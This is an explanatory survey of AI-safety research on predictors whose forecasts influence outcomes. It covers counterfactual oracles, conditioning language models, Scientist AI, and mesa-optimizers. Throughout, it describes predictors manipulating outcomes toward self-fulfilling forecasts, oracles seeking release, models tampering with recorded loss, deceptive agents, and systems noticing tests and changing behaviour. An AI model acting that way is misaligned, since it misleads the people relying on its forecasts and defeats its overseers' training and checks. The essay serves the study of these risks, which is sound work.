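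Hiding forecasts doesn't necessarily prevent this. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *Oracle paper* describes answers that would raise every oracle's chance of release, for instance because one freed oracle would free the rest. An oracle whose answer stays hidden could favour such an answer if it took its choice as a sign that similar oracles were giving the same answer.

Hudson and Treutlein hope that training produces causal predictors by default, since no prediction made in training affects any outcome. But they note that a capable acausal predictor would behave just like a causal one on the training data, so this is another choice that the data don't determine.

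### How hidden forecasts leak

The hidden-prediction procedure assumes that nobody learns a forecast when the draw hides it. In practice people usually want an answer, so they may rephrase the question and ask again. For this reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle a question whose answer was hidden.

Suppose that whenever the draw hides a forecast, the shortage office rewords the question and publishes the new answer. The same network gives nearly the same answer p both times, so the chance of a shortage in the "hidden" week is f(p), not 40%. Training then moves the forecast towards f(p), as it would with a stop-gradient, until it settles at 60%. If the office asks again in only half of the hidden weeks, the forecast settles at 47.5%, which isn't accurate for either kind of week. In the bank example, asking again would bring back all three fixed points.

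Predictors can also leak information about each other. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will see its own forecast, but accounts for people seeing the other company's. If the first oracle's forecast isn't a fixed point, the second predicts how people will react to it, the first adjusts its forecast in response, and this stops only when both give the same self-consistent answer.

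The effect is large even with simple forecasters. Suppose two shortage offices each hide 5% of their forecasts at random, and shoppers react to whichever forecasts they see. When one office hides its forecast, shoppers nearly always see the other's. Both offices then settle at about 58%, close to the fixed point, although neither trained on a week when its own forecast was public. If they hid their forecasts in the same weeks, both would learn 40%.

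Hudson and Treutlein add that a single oracle could run into the same problem if it predicted a world in which it didn't exist. People there would still want answers, so they might build another oracle, and the first would have to predict what the replacement said. Predicting a world in which no oracle is possible avoids this, but such a world never produces any outcomes to train on.

### Byrnes's case for a predictor without a self

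In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), Byrnes proposed a predictor that has no concept of itself in its model of the world. If it ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from the news that an AI project was using that machine, without concluding that it was the project. To look for a cancer cure, people would ask it for the most likely scenario in which scientists find one within ten years, then try the treatment it described. Byrnes argued that such a system would have no reason to deceive anyone or protect itself, because it wouldn't represent its calculations as events in the world.

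A commenter agreed that this oracle would probably be safe but said nobody knows how to build one. Something that affects the world can often predict it better if it knows about its own effects, so training might well produce that knowledge. Byrnes then corrected one of the essay's examples because he had realised that even Solomonoff induction might settle on a predictor that was aware of itself.

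About a month later, Byrnes described how an ordinary predictor might start to choose answers for their effects. In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (2019), a system must name a promising material for solar cells, and then receives journal articles about whichever material it names. The articles on pyrite are mostly confusing, and those on hematite are clear. If the system judges each answer by how plausible the whole continuation looks, it may rate pyrite lower because of the confusing articles that would follow.

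A commenter called interstice objected that this would be a mistake in reasoning. If naming pyrite always leads to pyrite articles, then those articles are no evidence against pyrite. Gradient descent would not encourage the mistake either, since each update only makes the word that actually came next more likely. Byrnes accepted the logic but expected practical systems to use shortcuts that sometimes get it wrong, as people do. By 2021 Byrnes saw it as one reasoning error among many and thought it would probably fade with more training.

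*Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* makes a more general argument. Gradient descent can build up an ability gradually if having a little of it already lowers the loss. When a network trains on settled answers, modeling the effects of its own calculations outside the computer doesn't lower the loss, so training has no first step toward that ability to reinforce. Byrnes calls this argument a low-confidence hunch.

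The argument also covers a network that corrupts the stored answer through a hardware flaw, as in Wei Dai's example. The training software calculates the gradient of the loss the developers wrote, which doesn't include the flaw. If a network came to exploit the flaw by chance, this training would be as likely to remove the behavior as to keep it, whereas training by trial and error would reinforce it.

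In the comments on *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Evan Hubinger replied that training can produce an ability without rewarding it, if the simplest network that predicts well has that ability. Byrnes answered that a network with no ability to plan in the real world should be simpler still and would predict answers that were already settled just as well. Hubinger doubted this, because the skills that prediction needs anyway, such as modelling the world and searching over strategies, might be enough to make a network able to plan. Another commenter pointed out that a network trained on enough text has to predict articles about security exploits and AI safety, so it will learn how programs can affect the world. Byrnes agreed, but thought a network could learn this about other programs without treating its own calculations as part of the same world.

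Byrnes gives a good reason to think that training on settled answers won't reinforce manipulation. It is more doubtful that a network can remain ignorant of its own influence, at least for today's language models. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI systems detected that they were being tested and changed their behaviour. Those systems have usually had other training besides prediction, so this doesn't refute Byrnes, but it shows that a network can connect what it knows about AI systems with its own situation.

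A predictor that doesn't account for the effects of its predictions can say things that become false when someone reads them. One commenter on the solar-cell essay gave the example "You aren't going to think about ice cream", and thought the most useful AI would make predictions that stay true after people hear them. Byrnes preferred to give up that usefulness. A system that chooses its outputs partly for their effects is pursuing a goal, and developers would have to make sure the goal was safe even if it was only to answer the question.

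### Asking the predictor about its own influence

Bengio and colleagues try to get accurate public forecasts without giving the predictor that choice. Their design, Scientist AI, trains a predictor on a fixed set of past data. An earlier paper on the design, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), conceded that even a predictor without goals would affect the world, because people act on its answers. In the 2026 paper, the predictor learns to predict that effect too, by answering questions of the form "if the system publishes forecast q, how likely is the event?" The training data can include small artificial cases in which a forecast changes its outcome.

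For the shortage forecast, the predictor would output 52% if given a published forecast of 40%, and 60% if given one of 60%. Ordinary software outside the network would compare these outputs and publish 60%, because that forecast stays accurate when published. In the bank example, the software would find that 10%, 60% and 90% all stay accurate, and would choose among them by a rule that people had written and could inspect, such as preferring the safest. If no forecast stays accurate, the software can publish one that comes close.

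Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that depends on what happened after the predictor's release, so that the predictor does not learn to steer outcomes. Developers also may not choose between saved versions of the network by how well they did in live use, since that would reward influence on outcomes. A later training run may include outcomes from after the release, but only as ordinary historical records.

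These rules address much of what the data would otherwise leave open, because they give the predictor examples of influence and a definite question about it. The safety case is theoretical, though. In it, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small but don't measure them. They concede that it is hard to tell from a system's behaviour whether its training met their formal requirement. They also leave open whether the guarantee holds when several such predictors interact, as in the example of the two companies' oracles.

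Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that counterfactual forecasts describe a world where nobody reads the answer, which is no longer the world of anyone who has read it. Heitzig is also uneasy about choosing among self-consistent answers, because a capable system might learn to exploit whatever rule makes the choice. Suppose a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and investors will read the answer. If 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate once announced, the oracle's choice among them helps decide her company's future.

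Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range fixed by a mathematical rule, so that it has nothing to choose. When higher forecasts make the event more likely, the range usually runs from the probability without a forecast to the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach from there. For the shortage office, the range is 40% to 60%. If shoppers act on any number in this range, the real chance of a shortage will be between 52% and 60%, so the report remains correct.

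If the chance of a bank run without a forecast is 10%, the newspaper would report a single figure, 10%, because that forecast is already self-consistent. Heitzig also describes a version that must include every self-fulfilling answer. Its range would run at least from 10% to 90%, which is little help to a depositor deciding whether to withdraw.

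## Conditioning a predictive model on worlds without its predictions

Developers can't change which outcomes an already trained language model learned from, but they can choose what to ask it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes treating the model as a predictor of what someone would observe, and steering it by telling it what that person has observed so far. If the model's own predictions might affect the answer, the developers describe a world in which those predictions have no effect on it.

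### Prompts as observations

A language model learns to predict the text that ends up in its training data. Hubinger and colleagues compare the process that collects this text to a camera, which records some parts of the world and misses others. To predict the text well, the model needs some representation of the world it came from. A prompt acts as footage from this camera. The model infers what kind of world would have produced the footage and predicts what the camera would record next.

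Conditioning on a later event also changes what a model infers about earlier ones. If a prompt includes a report that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was probably there yesterday. If it includes a report that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model that had little information about him might infer that he had gone home to his family, while a model that had information that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there had been an earthquake.

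Hubinger and colleagues mainly want to use predictive models to get work that people could have done, such as years of AI safety research, by describing a world in which people did it. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that there was no single solution. When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, a safety research organisation, it wrote an introduction announcing a full solution. The added detail changed the kind of document the model predicted, but it didn't produce a solution.

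A prompt can supply only observations. It can include a news article reporting that nobody has built a powerful AI, but the article may be false, and the model still has to infer how it came to be written.

### A myopic predictor can still favour a predictable world

Hubinger and colleagues assume the predictor is myopic, which lets them set aside the possibility that it would turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its later predictions.

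Myopia doesn't stop a predictor from using its influence on the outcome it is currently predicting, as the example of the newspaper and the bank run showed. Hubinger and colleagues expect the same problem with language models. Training on existing text neither rewards nor penalises using that influence, but the text includes people's reasoning about how others will react to forecasts, and the model can learn to reason that way too.

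Suppose investors ask a model to predict a share price a year from now and will trade on the answer. The model may look for a price that will still be right after they have traded. For example, predicting a fall could start a sell-off that causes the fall. If several prices would each prove correct if predicted, a myopic model that maximises expected accuracy has an incentive to pick the one whose outcome is most certain.

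Hubinger and colleagues worry about this because very predictable worlds are not generally good ones. They point out that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. Readers give some protection, since they wouldn't carry out a plan that the model predicted would end in catastrophe. But that only pushes the model towards predictable futures that look good to readers, who are poor judges of complicated events far in the future. Readers also sometimes have an incentive to help bring about an outcome they don't want. For example, anyone told that a share price will fall does better by selling, even if everyone would prefer that it didn't fall.

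They claim only that it is plausible that language models will generally maximise accuracy, and that this would be dangerous. A model that followed the reactions to its predictions for only a limited number of steps wouldn't necessarily be dangerous, but nobody knows which guess it would start from.

### Why an unlikely condition arouses suspicion

The remedies create another problem because they describe worlds that differ from the real one. When a prompt reports something very improbable, a good predictor considers other explanations for it. For example, the best explanation for an exceptionally strong game of chess was two exceptional human players in 1990, but a computer by 2022.

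Suppose the prompt reports that a complete solution to AI alignment appeared within a month. Researchers may have made extraordinarily fast progress, or a hidden superintelligent AI may have written the solution to mislead its readers. If the model assigns a higher probability to the hidden AI, it will predict what that AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues consider reading such text dangerous even if the model is no more intelligent than a person.

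Bayes' rule shows how quickly this can happen. Let m be the probability the model initially gives to a hidden AI that can fake whatever observations people will put in their prompts. Let c be the chance of the observation if there is no such AI. After seeing the observation, the model's probability for the hidden AI is

m / (m + (1 − m)c).

If m is 0.1%, the results are:

| Chance of the observation without a hidden AI (c) | Probability of a hidden AI after seeing it |
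|---|---|
| 5% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.001% | 99% |

So m limits how unlikely a condition can safely be. The relevant probability is the model's own estimate, which may be very different from the developers'. For future events, the developers could ask the model beforehand how likely it considers the condition. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to be much harder for alternative versions of the present.

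The model may also treat the condition as fiction. In informal tests, a GPT-3.5 model often judged newspaper extracts inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, although it accepted the same extracts with earlier dates. It didn't seem to be checking them carefully, since it accepted an article about midterm elections dated to a year without any. Hubinger and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

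### Worlds in which nobody reads the answer

The most direct remedy is to describe to the model a world where nobody sees its prediction. The shortage office could give the model a memo saying that its forecasts go straight into a locked archive. If the model treats the memo as true, it should forecast 40%, the chance of a shortage in a week without a published forecast. Unlike hidden-prediction training, this method doesn't require training the model again.

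People rarely build a powerful predictor and then ignore it. Conditioning on nobody seeing a prediction therefore also affects what else the model infers about the world. A broken printer might explain why nobody saw a weekly shortage forecast. But if governments relied on the system, the model might assign a higher probability to a deceptive AI having already taken over than to a mundane failure.

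Hubinger and colleagues prefer to have people commit in advance to ignoring the prediction if a random number generator, such as a quantum device, produces a certain result. The prompt then describes a world in which that result occurred. Because people really made the commitment, it doesn't make the described world strange. Also, no AI could influence a truly random draw.

The model, however, has only a report that the draw was random, so it may assign some probability to tampering. The effect depends on the odds. If the draw hides one forecast in 20, then c is 5%, and a 0.1% prior probability of tampering rises to 2% at most. If it hides one in a million, tampering by a hidden AI becomes a far more likely explanation than chance. The people in the predicted world might also take such a rare result as a sign that they were in a simulation, and behave differently.

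Other predictors cause a more serious failure. Another company's model may predict the unread answer, which brings back self-fulfilling predictions, as with the two companies' oracles. Hubinger and colleagues are "generally pessimistic" about conditioning on people ignoring the output. They think the model probably has to predict a world with no powerful AI.

### Questions about the past

Developers can also restrict their questions to the past, which the model's answers can't change. In one version, they ask only about the period between the end of the training data and the completion of the model. If the data end in June and developers finish the model in December, they can ask what a newspaper printed in September. The model has seen nothing from that period that could contradict the prompt, but developers can ask about only a few months of history.

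The other version describes a different earlier past, such as one with a nuclear war in 2020. A model trained on text from 2022 has evidence that this war didn't happen, so it may respond as if the prompt is fiction or someone has manipulated the evidence. Hubinger and colleagues think this version would be very promising if models could learn to handle such prompts, because it could cover long periods without any other AIs.

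Both versions can fail if the model takes its own existence into account. It might treat its existence as fixed and predict only histories that lead to its creation, which would put a predictor back into the imagined world. Hubinger and colleagues think this might be acceptable if the resulting self-fulfilling prophecies worked only in the imagined world, but some might work in the real one too. The model could also reason acausally about similar models and choose an answer that would come true if they all gave it.

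### Worlds without powerful AI

The prompt could also rule out other predictors by stating that a disaster had destroyed the world's chip factories, or that computing had become much more expensive. Hubinger and colleagues consider a nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough AI safety researchers alive to continue their work for a long time. The model only has to assign the event a reasonably high probability, so the event can be undesirable.

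A ruined chip industry makes it less likely that someone will build a powerful AI later, but one could already exist and have faked the news. Setting the scenario in the past helps, since a model should assign a lower probability to a hidden superintelligence in 2010 than today. But for the best protection, developers would have to train the model only on data from before the scenario's date, which would make it less capable.

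The model might also assign significant probability to its training data having come from a simulation run by a future AI, which could make anything happen next. Moving the date doesn't lower that probability. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that any prompt can solve this problem and think developers will probably need tools for inspecting the model's internals.

Such a world is also limited to work that people could do. If a task is beyond any group of people, the model will predict that an AI completed it. Doing a long project in stages doesn't avoid this, because if developers feed a year of predicted research back in as the starting point, the input shows a year of research appearing overnight, which also suggests an AI. Many short, separate runs avoid that problem, but if each has an independent 2% chance of imitating a deceptive AI, developers should expect about one such output in every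 50 runs.

Hubinger and colleagues still consider careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models, although they don't expect it to remain safe as models become much more capable. Conditioning is less useful for forecasting, because the shortage office needs to know what will happen next week in a world that contains both its forecast and other AIs. Heitzig's objection to counterfactual forecasts applies to all of these remedies.

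### How well the predictor picture fits current models

These methods work only if the model is a predictor. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues thought this plausible for models that had only learned to predict text. They were less sure about models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes outputs more likely if human raters, or a model of their judgements, score them highly.

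They call the optimistic view the *RLHF conditioning hypothesis*. It holds that the model is still predicting text after this training, but as if a prompt had told it that the text was of a highly rated kind. A result by Korbak and colleagues supports it. Developers often add a penalty, called a KL penalty, for moving too far from the original model's outputs. If π₀(x) is the probability that the original model gives to text x, r(x) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result of training is

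π(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β).

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reward acting as evidence. If the original model flatters the user in 10% of its answers and raters give flattery one extra point, the trained model flatters in 23% of answers with β = 1, and in 94% with a weaker penalty of β = 0.2.

The formula only describes how often each output appears. A network could produce the same outputs at the same frequencies by predicting a flatterer or by planning how to please the rater. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways it might come to plan. The original model already needs some machinery for planning in order to predict people, and reinforcement learning could lead it to use that machinery to choose its own outputs. Alternatively, a complicated condition might take up more space in the weights than a simple goal plus the ability to work out what earns a reward. If the model pursues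 a goal of its own, changing the condition wouldn't stop it.

Describing language models as predictors fits current models less well than those of 2023. At that time, according to Hubinger and colleagues, pre-training on text used the vast majority of the computing power, and they guessed that later training mostly drew out abilities the model already had. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, often rewarding a model for completing a task regardless of how unlikely the text it writes is.

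Bengio and colleagues point out that RLHF explicitly rewards outputs for their effects on evaluators' preferences. This is an influence term with the evaluators in place of the shoppers. Reinforcement learning doesn't have to reward influence, since the forecasters trained on settled questions earned rewards only for accuracy. So what the training rewards matters at least as much as the amount of training.

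Even if the conditioning hypothesis is true, it may not make current assistants safe for this use. Training for helpfulness is consistent with conditioning the model on either "this is a very helpful AI" or "this is an AI pretending to be helpful", and the ratings may not distinguish the two. In both cases the model is predicting an AI, which Hubinger and colleagues wanted to avoid. In the comments on the Alignment Forum version of the paper, Hubinger added that a model's understanding of its own situation matters more in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, because the model acts directly in the world. A model with that understanding can also better account for its own influence.

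### How Scientist AI handles influence

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 paper on Scientist AI, accepted that when several predictions would each come true if made, even a purely predictive AI effectively chooses among them. According to Heitzig, two other papers from the programme proposed asking only counterfactual questions. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues instead ask what will happen once the prediction is public, and they change how the predictor represents both evidence and its own forecasts. They wouldn't start from an existing language model.

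The training data distinguish measured or proved facts from claims people have made. For each claim, the predictor must also estimate whether it is true. Developers could then ask about a world where no powerful AI exists, instead of one where an article says that none exists. This works only if factual wording keeps its ordinary meaning in areas where the data consist almost entirely of claims. Bengio and colleagues expect that it will, but treat this as an assumption that developers need to test.

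The predictor also treats a published forecast as an *intervention*, meaning something set from outside. Suppose the shortage office asks what would happen if it published 97%. The predictor infers nothing about the past from that number and adjusts its estimate only for how shoppers would respond, which gives f(0.97), or about 75%. If it treated the number as an observation instead, it might infer that the office had discovered a serious supply problem and raise its estimate.

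Withholding a forecast can also be treated as an intervention. The predictor can then give the 40% chance for a week in which nobody reads the forecast without accounting for why anyone would ignore it. Unlike a prompt, the intervention therefore doesn't give the predictor evidence that something unusual happened. It doesn't remove the influence of other companies' predictors.

Bengio and colleagues use the same comparison as a safety check. Ordinary software outside the predictor withholds a forecast if publishing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by more than a set limit. If the chance of a bank run is 10% without a forecast, announcing 90% raises the log-odds by 4.4, while announcing 10% leaves them unchanged. A limit of 0.5 would block only the 90% forecast. But if the harm were a shortage, the same limit would block the office's only accurate forecast, because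 publishing 60% raises the log-odds by 0.8.

The check assumes that saying nothing is the safe choice. It also evaluates each forecast separately, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many individually acceptable forecasts could together have a large effect.

Their design can include a stop-gradient as well, though not on the outcome of a forecast. One suggested training objective is

J = J_past(Q_past; D) + J_future(Q_future; ⊥Q_past),

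where D is the fixed training data, Q_past contains the predictor's beliefs about the past and its causes, and Q_future contains its forecasts. Training fits the beliefs to the data, then fits the forecasts to those beliefs while treating the beliefs as constants. If the predictor has concluded that panic buying caused earlier shortages, it can't revise that explanation to make next winter's forecasts come out differently.

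They have not yet analysed whether this construction meets their formal requirement, *consequence-invariance*. Roughly, this means training must not favour one possible future over another if the two are equally likely beforehand and interchangeable given the predictor's prior knowledge.

They illustrate the idea with a number that starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. If the published chance of "up" is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the real chance, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor could therefore keep the number near 10, with no loss of accuracy, if it publishes 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above.

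A consequence-invariant predictor couldn't do this. It would have to treat mirror-image positions symmetrically, so if it announced a 75% chance of "up" at 5, it would have to announce a 75% chance of "down" at −5. It could still pull the number back towards 0, because that pull is symmetric. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They require the symmetry only of the training process, since a partly trained predictor will almost certainly break it through ordinary errors.

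A bank run and a quiet week aren't symmetric outcomes, so symmetry gives little protection in the newspaper's case. The outcome still depends on the software's rule for choosing among accurate forecasts.

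## Whether the trained model may search for convenient outcomes

A stop-gradient restricts how training adjusts a network's weights, but not what the network computes with those weights when it answers a question. The trained network could still compute which answer would lead to the best outcome.

*Inner search* is a learned process inside a model that compares possible outputs against a goal. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a model that does this a mesa-optimizer. Take again the shortage office's network that trained only on settled questions but knows how shoppers react to forecasts. When the office asks about next week, the network might do the following:

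1. List some possible announcements, such as 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%.
2. Estimate the chance of a shortage after each one, which gives 56%, 60%, 64%, 68% and 72%.
3. Calculate the expected score of each announcement.
4. Output the announcement with the highest expected score, which is 80%.

In training, the event was already over, so step 2 gave the same probability for every announcement, and the best announcement was always the honest one. The same steps later overstate the danger because the shoppers' reaction determines the answer, even though no gradient ever passed through the shoppers.

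If the office keeps training on live outcomes with a stop-gradient, the training will correct this search, because the fit term at 80% is −0.24. But it can't correct a search that considers only accurate forecasts. In the bank example, the accurate forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%, and the fit term is zero at each. If a model worked out all three and always published 90%, training would never push it towards 10%.

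### The Predict-O-Matic

Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), part of the *Partial Agency* series, is about a machine that learns to predict whatever people ask it, and the people around it who argue about whether it will manipulate them. An intern points out that several predictions might each come true if announced, so the machine will need some way to choose among them. A mathematician answers that the learning algorithm only makes outputs more like past observations, and that it might cycle forever without reaching a self-fulfilling prophecy. An economist compares the algorithm to a prediction market, where a trader can profit by causing an event that nobody else expected.

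Late in the story, the machine influences someone's personality in a way that lowers its short-term accuracy. This would not help a system whose only goal was a high current score, but an inner search can have any goal that happened to produce good predictions in training.

Demski, who was very uncertain about the answer, later said the ending was partly meant to show that none of the characters had got it right. Hubinger noticed that the characters all argue about where training ends up in the long run and ignore which kinds of model it tends to find. Search inside the model might appear simply because it is a compact way to predict well, even if training never rewards manipulation.

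A model also has to recognise that its own output has effects before it can search for convenient outcomes. John_Maxwell argued that a predictor wouldn't normally recognise this. Its picture of the world might include a machine that makes accurate predictions, but it would treat that machine like any other object, just as people have brains and still have to learn neuroscience by observation. Hubinger replied that such a network would store the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes its predictions and once in its picture of the world. Training favours simple networks, so he expected the two to merge. Maxwell wasn't persuaded, because the network would first have to recognise the machine in its picture of the world as itself.

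Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, thought that if a model's predictions affect the outcomes it trains on, training will favour models that find fixed points. Finnveden agreed that a model probably wouldn't look for fixed points if it trained on outcomes it couldn't affect and then stopped learning.

### Aiming at the recorded loss

Wei Dai's example of a model that overwrites the correct answer is a case of inner search with an unfortunate goal. In the comments on *Partial Agency*, Dai's argument has five steps:

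1. Training on questions and answers could produce a network that searches for outputs that serve a goal about the real world.
2. That goal could be a low recorded loss. The network might care about the number in the memory location that stores the loss, or about the difference between its output and the stored answer.
3. A network with this goal would give good answers to a very wide range of questions, so it would do well in training.
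4. There are limits to how far better answers can lower the loss.
5. A capable enough network could find an output that triggers a flaw in the software or hardware that processes it, and so overwrite the loss or the stored answer.

For the shortage office, no forecast gets the expected squared error below 0.232, but a network that announces 100% and changes the record to "shortage" gets an error of zero.

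Hubinger objected to the second step. He expected learned goals to be simple, quick to evaluate and easy to define from the network's inputs. For example, evolution gave people an aversion to pain rather than a wish to spread their DNA, which would have required them to know what DNA is. A goal about a memory location similarly requires a detailed model of the computer. He made an exception for deceptive models, which behave well in training to protect some other goal and might tamper with the record to achieve it.

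Dai answered that networks with the simpler goals wouldn't predict as well. Dai argued that if the questions were diverse enough, more training with enough computing power should eventually produce a network that aimed to reduce the recorded loss, but conceded that training might produce a deceptive model first. Demski's intuition was that Hubinger was probably right, but Demski still wanted a theory of partial agency to account for Dai's case.

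Dai's answer is convincing if the goal is to *predict* the record. Suppose a careless clerk records a shortage in 5% of the weeks that didn't have one. If the true chance of a shortage is 30%, the record will show one 33.5% of the time. Ordinary training then rewards a forecast of 33.5% over a forecast of 30%, because its expected squared error is about 0.001 lower.

But as Byrnes argued about hardware flaws, ordinary training doesn't reward *changing* the record. A network would tamper with it only because of a goal it had already acquired for other reasons.

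Byrnes also described how a network could acquire such a goal gradually. Suppose its goal is at first attached to the right concept in its model of the world, X, "accurate answers". As it learns about the computer it runs on, it forms another concept, Y, "what the memory location for the correct answer contains". X and Y always match, so the network links them. The goal may then spread from X to Y or move there entirely, which would give the network a goal of having certain bits in memory.

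Byrnes thought this could happen after training ended, provided the system kept improving its model of the world. Continued training would make it worse, because mistakes in the recorded answers make Y match the training signal better than X. He claimed only that the shift was possible and said it probably depended on how the system was built. It seems most plausible for a system that stores its goal separately from its knowledge and never stops learning.

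### One structure that collects all the gains

Demski's argument that training discourages manipulation relied on parasites, which are weights that benefit from an easy-to-predict week without incurring the loss from the exaggeration that caused it. *Partial Agency* makes an exception for inner search, where all the gradients feed through one coherent structure and other parts of the network lack the information to take advantage of its strategy.

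In the earlier example, a parasite could take over because well-stocked shelves make a quiet week easy to predict. Suppose instead that a search steered the supermarkets in some complicated way, and only the search could compute what would follow. The other weights could not then use the result to improve predictions, so all the gains from predicting it would go to the search.

The search would still score somewhat worse on every exaggerated forecast, and the later gains would make up for this only if the same weights produced both the exaggeration and the later predictions. So Demski's point explains how an inner search could survive training once it existed, but not why one would appear. Demski also noted that an inner search needn't manipulate anything during training. It could answer each training question on its merits while having longer-term goals, or it could have a short-sighted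 goal that had little to do with accuracy.

This matters for Scientist AI's safety case. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns are rare among possible predictors, and training doesn't directly reward them. As a rough illustration, if a disaster required errors in the same direction on 20 questions, and each error had an independent 10% chance, the probability of all 20 would be one in 10²⁰.

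But a single inner search with a single goal could produce all 20 errors together. This doesn't invalidate the proof, which doesn't assume that errors are independent. It means one has to count the networks that contain such a search and determine whether training favours them for some other reason, such as their simplicity.

### Is accuracy a simple goal?

*Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that predicts best will probably be a consequentialist (a system that chooses its outputs for their consequences), because consequentialists are more general than collections of rules of thumb. A commenter objected that developers fit a model to past observations and extrapolate, rather than trapping an existing agent in a box and ordering it to predict. That describes the training correctly, but it doesn't tell us what the fitted model does internally.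 As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, gradient descent can produce an inner optimiser in any flexible model, including one that predicts the next word, and nothing guarantees that the inner optimiser's goal matches the training loss.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues are more optimistic about predictors than about other kinds of AI. They list nine things that a language model might be internally and discard four that they don't expect to persist in very capable models:

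- A loose collection of heuristics couldn't predict people, who plan.
- A model of which word tends to follow which would lack the necessary understanding of the world.
- A simulator that picks one person at a time to imitate would have the same problem, since what people write depends on their surroundings.
- An agent that pursued a stand-in for accuracy, such as correct grammar, would eventually predict worse than one that pursued accuracy.

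The table shows the other five. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish them by what each predicts, which they call its camera, and by how each turns that prediction into an output.

| Possible structure | What it tries to foresee | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss minimiser | What the training data would contain, supposing that it is in training | The answer with the lowest loss |
| Long-run accuracy maximiser | Future prompts and their correct continuations | Answers that give the best total accuracy, even if some are worse |
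| Deceptive agent | Whatever its own goal concerns, such as the number of paperclips | The answer that best serves that goal |
| General inductor | Every computable process that might be producing its data | An average over those processes, weighted by their probability |
| Predictor with a fixed data source | A physical process, such as what appears on certain websites from 2015 to 2022 | What it expects to observe next |

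Their argument for the honest structures compares how much information each goal requires. Any model that predicts text well already needs a detailed picture of the world, so that requirement doesn't favour one structure over another. Given that picture, "predict the next observation" takes very little extra information to specify. "Satisfy human preferences" takes far more, because the model has to pick out human preferences from everything else it knows. A deceptive agent needs less because it stores only a simple goal of its own and works out what its trainers want when necessary. That gives it a big advantage over a model whose actual goal is to satisfy human preferences, but hardly any over a predictor.

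Suppose, for illustration, that each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves the chance that training finds it, and that the deceptive agent's goal takes 20 bits. If a goal of satisfying human preferences takes 50 bits, training is about a billion times more likely to find the deceptive agent. If the prediction goal takes 22 bits, the ratio is only four to one. Training would still favor the deceptive agent, so the argument works only if the prediction goal is about as simple as the simplest alternatives, and Hubinger and colleagues think it is.

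The complication is that a predictor needs a "camera", a representation of where its data come from that extends to unfamiliar cases, such as a world where nobody is left to collect any text. The simplest solution is probably the general inductor, but it would give significant weight to the possibility that a future AI is simulating its data, and ruling that out takes extra information. A deceptive agent doesn't have to store any rule about the data source because it can work out, case by case, which answers would get it the most power. But it also needs a camera of some kind, to observe progress toward its own goal. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think the outcome depends mostly on which camera is simpler, and they suggest collecting the training data in as simple a way as possible.

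They give two further reasons for optimism. Pre-training initially gives a model little reason to understand its own situation, although that understanding eventually helps it predict, for instance, what AI companies will write about their models. Pre-training also doesn't directly reward long-term goals, although training can still teach a model to prepare for later words in the same text. However, a model needs planning machinery to predict people, which counts against this optimism.

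For the shortage office, though, the worrying structure is the loss minimiser in the first row of the table. It needn't be deceptive, and its goal is about as simple as an honest predictor's. If it thinks its prediction affects the outcome, it has a reason to choose a prediction that leads to a convenient outcome. The simplicity of accuracy as a goal doesn't determine whether a network reports what it expects or chooses the output with the lowest loss. Hudson and Treutlein's point about the score-maximiser's extra calculation is more useful for that question.

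Even an honest predictor could cause harm through how it computes its predictions. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a predictor that searches for an algorithm to solve a hard subproblem, then finds and runs one with a harmful goal. An agent that cared about the consequences would try to avoid this, but a pure predictor has no reason to. A predictor might also treat the rest of the world as a resource for computing its predictions, and rearrange it for that purpose. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that behavioural tests could reliably detect this second problem. They hope that models will naturally draw the right boundary between themselves and the world, or that developers will be able to check the boundary by inspecting a model's internals.

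### What trained networks turn out to contain

Networks can learn to search. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed a network that had learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The network had no built-in search procedure. They found that it stores planned moves in particular parts of its memory, and extends its plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which allows another route to form. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 planning channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Four networks from separate training runs had similar structures.

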